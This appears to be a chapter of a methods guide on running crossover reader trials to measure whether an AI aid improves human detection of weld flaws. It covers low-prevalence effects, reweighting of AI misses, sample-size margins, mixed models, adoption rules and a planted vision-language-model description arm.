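In a crossover trial, each participant works under every condition. The organizers make two matched sets of sections, A and B. They pair flaws that are alike in size, position, background noise and whether the AI flags them, and toss a coin to decide which flaw in each pair goes into A. They then assign five analysts to each of four schedules.

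| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A without AI | Set B with AI |
| 2 | Set A with AI | Set B without AI |
| 3 | Set B without AI | Set A with AI |
| 4 | Set B with AI | Set A without AI |

Having half the inspectors work first with AI and then without it, and the other half the reverse, cancels the effect of practice. Suppose inspectors score 5 points better in their second session because they know the task. If everyone started without AI, a true gain of 10 points from AI would look like 15. With the split schedule, the half who start without AI show a gain of 15, the half who start with it show a gain of 5, and the average is 10. Any difference in difficulty between the sets of items cancels in the same way.

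An effect that carries over from one session to the next does not cancel out. Analysts who start with the AI might search less thoroughly afterwards, which would lower their unaided scores and make the AI look better. The organizers can check whether analysts who started with the AI had different combined scores for the two sessions from those who started without it. Because this check compares different people, it would reveal only a large effect.

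No analyst sees the same flaw twice, so none can rely on remembering it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) used this design with three conditions, giving each of 15 readers nine different cases, three per condition. Many medical trials instead show readers the same cases twice, so that differences between cases don't affect the comparison, but this relies on readers forgetting the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between such sessions. A four-week gap is sensible here too, because virtual flaws made from the same crack may look familiar.

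Having inspectors examine a few specimens twice is still useful because it shows how consistent they are. The FAA protocol suggests labeling specimens so that inspectors don't know when they are examining one again. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, five inspectors read every simulated X-ray image twice.

If an aid shows its marks only after the inspector has finished, the inspector can give an unaided answer and then an aided one on the same section, which saves a session. But inspectors who know that marks are coming may put less effort into the unaided answer, which exaggerates the aid's benefit. To counter this, the FDA suggests ending a random share of cases after the unaided answer, and telling the person reading the case only then that no marks will follow.

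### When flaws are rare

A quarter of the sections in this trial contain a flaw, while an analyst at work may read thousands of sections for each flaw. People miss targets more often when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory search task that the study of optional marks cites, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when a hundredth did.

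Radiologists also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, which still left cancer in only about 1% of the mammograms. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers. Some of the difference may come from knowing that the sitting was an experiment.

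*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change, and professionals showed about the same shift as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average shift may be smaller.

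An enriched trial will therefore probably overstate the share of flaws analysts find in service, both with and without AI. It could overstate or understate the gain from AI. If unaided analysts are unusually alert during the trial, the AI can help them less. But the AI's marks are also more likely to be right than in service. If it flags 54 of the 60 flaws and 9 of the 180 clean sections, 86% of its marks are right, whereas at the same rates with one flaw per 1,000 sections, fewer than 2% would be. Wrong marks may also do more harm in service, since one earlier laboratory study found that they were more harmful when targets were rare.

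To limit these problems, the analysts can rate their confidence right after each yes or no, which lets the organizers draw ROC curves. These curves should change less with prevalence than the detection rate does, because prevalence mainly affects how willing analysts are to report a flaw. The organizers should not tell analysts during the trial whether each answer was right. Caruso and colleagues found that such feedback makes the shift in willingness larger, and analysts rarely get it at work. The analysts could know that flaws are more common than usual but not how common, as in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*.

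None of this shows how large the effect is. Testing 60 flaws per condition at a prevalence of 1% would take each analyst 200 hours of reading per condition. A shorter test would follow Evans and colleagues and seed virtual flaws in ordinary work. Each of the 20 analysts would meet three flaws with the AI and three without it, in about 20 hours of reading. The 60 observations per condition would be enough to estimate each detection rate to within about 12 points. This would reveal a drop as large as the 18 points in the hospital, but not a drop of five points. The analysts must agree beforehand to the possibility of seeded flaws. Evans and colleagues told radiologists that a case was seeded only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and a plant could use the same rule to prevent needless repairs.

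### Flaws that the AI misses

If an analyst reads 60 flaws in the aided condition and the AI flags 90% of them, the AI misses only six. These six show whether the analyst still searches independently. If the analyst finds two of them, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate on flaws the AI misses is 4% to 78%.

The trial should include more AI errors than would occur naturally. The organizers can produce several hundred virtual flaws, run the AI on them and pick out as many of its misses as they need. For example, each set could contain 20 flaws that the AI misses and 40 that it flags. The organizers can raise the number of false marks on clean sections in the same way, for example from 9 to 36.

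The raw detection rates will then be wrong for ordinary use, where the AI misses 10% of flaws rather than the third it misses in the trial. The organizers correct for this by giving each flaw the AI missed a weight of 0.3 (10% divided by 33.3%) and each flaw it flagged a weight of 1.35 (90% divided by 66.7%).

| | 40 flaws the AI flags | 20 flaws it misses | Raw average | Reweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
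| Unaided | 72% | 52% | 65% | 70% |
| Aided | 85% | 35% | 68% | 80% |

The raw averages show a gain of three points, and the reweighted averages show the true gain of 10. The reweighted aided rate is the formula for D from the section on wrong aids, with the AI's share set back to 90%. The trial also shows that the AI lowers detection of the flaws it misses by 17 points, which can't be seen in the average.

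A simpler way to simulate the AI's misses would be to remove its marks from flaws it had found. Laboratory studies often use simulated marks. Volunteers in the study of optional marks saw 100 images with a cancer, and 60 had a correct mark, 20 had a mark in the wrong place and 20 had none. But a flaw that the AI really misses may be unusually faint, and removing marks at random would not reproduce this.

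The FDA recommends against choosing extra cases based on how the device performs on them. One way to follow that advice is to sample cases so that the AI is as accurate in the trial as in the full collection, as *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* did. This keeps the overall result simple to interpret but leaves few AI errors to study.

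Reweighting corrects the average for the extra AI misses, but not for any change they cause in analysts' behavior. Analysts who keep finding unmarked flaws may stop trusting the AI and search harder than they would at work. Withholding feedback helps, because analysts then learn of a miss only when they find the flaw themselves. The organizers can also keep the natural share of misses in the first half of each session and put the extra ones in the second half. If aided analysts get better at finding flaws the AI missed in the second half and unaided analysts do not get better at finding the same flaws, the extra misses have probably made the aided analysts more careful. The organizers should then use the first half for the main result.

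### How many inspectors

Suppose analysts detect 70% of flaws unaided and 80% aided, and that the true gain differs between analysts with a standard deviation of 0.08. Three things make one analyst's measured gain uncertain. Chance in the unaided score has a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 / 60 = 0.0035, and chance in the aided score has a variance of 0.80 × 0.20 / 60 = 0.0027. The real differences between analysts add 0.08² = 0.0064. For n analysts, the 95% margin on the average gain is

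margin = t × √(0.0035 + 0.0027 + 0.0064) / √n

The multiplier t allows for having estimated the spread from a small group. It is 2.09 for 20 analysts and 2.78 for five.

| Analysts | Average gain | Chance that the interval excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 ± 0.14 | about 33% |
| 10 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | about 70% |
| 20 | 0.10 ± 0.05 | about 97% |

A trial with five analysts would therefore probably miss a real gain of 10 points. Adding analysts narrows the margin more than adding flaws does, and with less extra reading. Giving 20 analysts 240 flaws per condition quadruples the total reading and narrows the margin to ±0.042, while recruiting 40 analysts doubles the reading and narrows it to ±0.036.

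The figure of 0.08 is a guess. If the gain varied between analysts by 0.15, the margin with 20 of them would be ±0.08. A small pilot can give a better estimate. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) used a pilot this way and calculated that four readers would each need to read 160 cases.

Oversampling flaws the AI misses barely reduces the precision of the overall estimate. With 20 analysts, the margin on the overall gain rises from about ±0.052 to ±0.054. The margin on the 0.17 loss for flaws the AI misses shrinks from ±0.14 to ±0.08, if this loss also varies between analysts by 0.08. If false-call rates are about 2% unaided and 3% aided, and the change varies between analysts by two points, the trial can estimate the average change to within about 1.2 points, which is precise enough to test the three-point limit.

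### Treating flaws as a sample too

The calculation above treats the set of flaws as fixed, so its interval describes only what would happen if other analysts read the same 120 flaws in sets A and B. Plant operators also need to know about flaws that were not in the trial, and flaws of the same size are not interchangeable. According to Lindgren, in *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics*, their eddy-current signals can differ by more than 20% of the screen height.

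If the aid helps a lot with some flaws and does harm with others, so that its benefit varies between flaws with a standard deviation of 0.25, the 120 flaws add 0.25² / 120, or about 0.0005, to the variance of the average gain. That variance was 0.0006 with 20 analysts, so the margin grows from ±0.05 to about ±0.07. With 120 flaws, adding more analysts could not bring the margin below about ±0.045.

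Virtual flaws make this problem worse, because many of them may come from the same crack. If 120 flaws came from 12 cracks, and the aid helped equally with every copy of the same crack, the trial would in effect have 12 flaws. Variation between cracks alone would then give a margin of about ±0.16.

Medical researchers call the remedy multi-reader, multi-case analysis. It treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. One way to do this is a mixed model, which extends the earlier equation for inspectors:

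ln(p/(1 − p)) = b0 + b1 ln a + c·A + d·S + u + v·A + w + x·A

As before, c is the average effect of the aid, u is an inspector's personal shift, and v is a second personal shift that applies only with the aid (A = 1). The new term d is the effect of practice in the second session (S = 1). Each flaw also has two new terms, where w is the difficulty that its size does not explain and x is the aid's effect specific to that flaw. If several virtual flaws share a source crack, the model needs similar terms for the crack.

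Another way to calculate the interval is to resample the results. The analyst draws 20 inspectors at random from the 20 in the trial, allowing repeats, then draws flaws in the same way and recalculates the gain. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the gains form the interval. If the flaws are virtual, the analyst should draw source cracks and include all the flaws made from each one.

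*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) used both methods for 32 readers. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026), which tested a VLM that helps doctors find fractures, had three readers and resampled only the examinations. Its interval therefore applies to those three readers and is weak evidence of how other doctors would do.

A trial can also give each inspector only part of a larger collection. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 radiologists split 480 prostate scans, reading 30 each. The larger collection reduces the uncertainty that comes from the cases, but this design is practical only if new cases are easy to get. For welds, the limit would be the supply of source cracks.

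### What to report

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Probability of detection by flaw size | One curve per condition, with every inspector's own curve on the same plot |
| False calls | Share of clean sections reported in each condition, at the natural rate of false marks |
| Spread between inspectors | Standard deviations of detection, false calls and the aid's effect |
| Detection of flaws the AI missed | Aided and unaided rates on matched flaws, before reweighting |
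| Acceptance of false AI marks | Share of falsely marked clean sections that inspectors report, compared with unaided reports on matched sections |
| Rejection of correct AI marks | Share of correctly marked flaws that inspectors do not report |
| Time | Average time for clean and flawed sections separately |
| AI alone | Detection and false calls on the same sections |

The organizers should report inspection times separately for flawed and unflawed sections, because flawed sections take longer and the trial has far more of them than a plant would. They can then use the prevalence of flaws in the plant to estimate how long a real inspection would take.

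The organizers can also use the unaided readings to test whether the AI is better than a second analyst. Ten analysts read each set without AI, so the organizers can pair them afterwards and count a flaw as found if either member of a pair reported it. They also count the false calls of both members. Comparing these pairs with single aided analysts needs no extra readings.

Spencer and colleagues recommend publishing the complete data without the names of inspectors or facilities, so that others can analyze them. This would be especially useful here, because different laboratories drew different conclusions from the first virtual round robin.

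### A decision rule

The organizers could agree beforehand that the plant will adopt the aid if three conditions hold:

1. The whole 95% interval for the gain in detection is above zero.
2. The whole interval for the change in the false-call rate is below three percentage points.
3. For flaws deeper than 5 mm, the interval rules out a loss of detection of five points or more.

Deep flaws have their own condition because average detection could improve while inspectors miss more of the dangerous ones. Lindgren makes the same point about aircraft, where safety depends on the largest flaw that an inspection could miss. Flaws that the AI missed don't need a separate condition, because the reweighted gain already includes any losses in detecting them.

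The plant doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because it adopts an aid only if the aid meets all three conditions. To be adopted, a bad aid would have to pass the test for a condition it doesn't really meet, and the chance of that is at most 2.5%. But requiring all three conditions also makes good aids fail more often. If a good aid had a 90% chance of meeting each condition independently, it would have only a 73% chance of meeting all three.

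The rule should also cover the case where the interval includes zero. A result of 0.10 ± 0.14 doesn't show that the aid is useless. But if the organizers are free to keep adding inspectors until the result looks good, a useless aid will eventually pass. They could instead plan one extension in advance, with a fixed number of extra inspectors and a stricter test.

A plant deciding whether to keep the inspector at all needs a different rule. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose keeping a person and an AI together only if the pair is demonstrably better than both the person alone and the AI alone. They reanalyzed 8,723 readings from six clinical settings. In all six, clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone.

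In the weld example, the AI finds 90% of flaws and aided analysts find 80%, so the aided analysts would fail this test on detection. But suppose the AI wrongly marks 5% of clean sections as flawed and aided analysts wrongly mark 3%. With one flaw per 1,000 sections, using the AI alone would find one more flaw in every 10,000 sections and make about 200 more false calls. The comparison should therefore combine misses and false calls, using weights that the organizers set before the trial.

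### An extra arm for a vision-language model

The same trial could test whether descriptions from a VLM change what inspectors find. This needs a third matched set, C, and a third condition in which text accompanies the AI's marks. Three groups of seven inspectors would rotate through the sets so that each set appears equally often under each condition, and each inspector would work through the conditions in random order.

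The organizers should prepare the descriptions in advance instead of letting a vision-language model (VLM) write them live. Real hallucinations may occur mostly on difficult flaws, so comparing correct and false descriptions would mix the effect of the description with the effect of the flaw's difficulty. Randomly choosing which flaws get a false description for each inspector balances difficulty on average. The false descriptions should copy errors that a VLM has made on similar scans and match the correct descriptions in length and fluency.

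| Weld sections | Planted text | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that the AI marks | Correct description | 20 |
| Flaw that the AI marks | Accurate description of the signal, attributed to weld geometry | 10 |
| Flaw that the AI marks | Description that puts the flaw on the wrong side of the weld | 10 |
| Flaw that the AI misses | Statement that there is no indication | 10 |
| Flaw that the AI misses | None | 10 |
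| Clean section with a false mark | Detailed description of a flaw | 18 |
| Clean section with a false mark | None | 18 |
| Clean section without a mark | Statement that there is no indication | 72 |
| Clean section without a mark | None | 72 |

The flaws that the AI misses test whether text saying there is no flaw does more harm than a missing mark. Half of the unmarked clean sections also have no text, because otherwise a missing description would suggest a flaw. The descriptions that attribute the signal to weld geometry test whether inspectors would repeat the error made at Palisades when given a fluent explanation for it.

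The wording of the AI's recommendations must stay the same throughout the trial, because *The message matters* found that changing a computer aid's recommendation affected how many rare cancers people detected. The organizers should tell inspectors beforehand that the AI can be wrong, but wait until afterwards to tell them that some errors were planted. Readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did not know about the design either, and they first saw five correct AI findings meant to build their trust. A weld trial should instead give inspectors the training that the plant intends to use, since artificially raising their trust could exaggerate the harm from the AI's errors.

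With 21 inspectors, the trial could estimate the difference between a written denial and a missing mark to within about 10 points. It could therefore detect a loss like the 21-point drop among game testers when both the description and the verdict were wrong, but it could easily miss a 5-point loss.

The planted errors show how much harm each kind of hallucination does, but how often a VLM makes each kind has to be measured separately on real scans. If a denial lowers detection of a missed flaw from 35% to 20%, a VLM that denies one flaw in ten lowers overall detection by 1.5 percentage points. A VLM that denies one in three lowers it by five points, which is half of the gain in the example.
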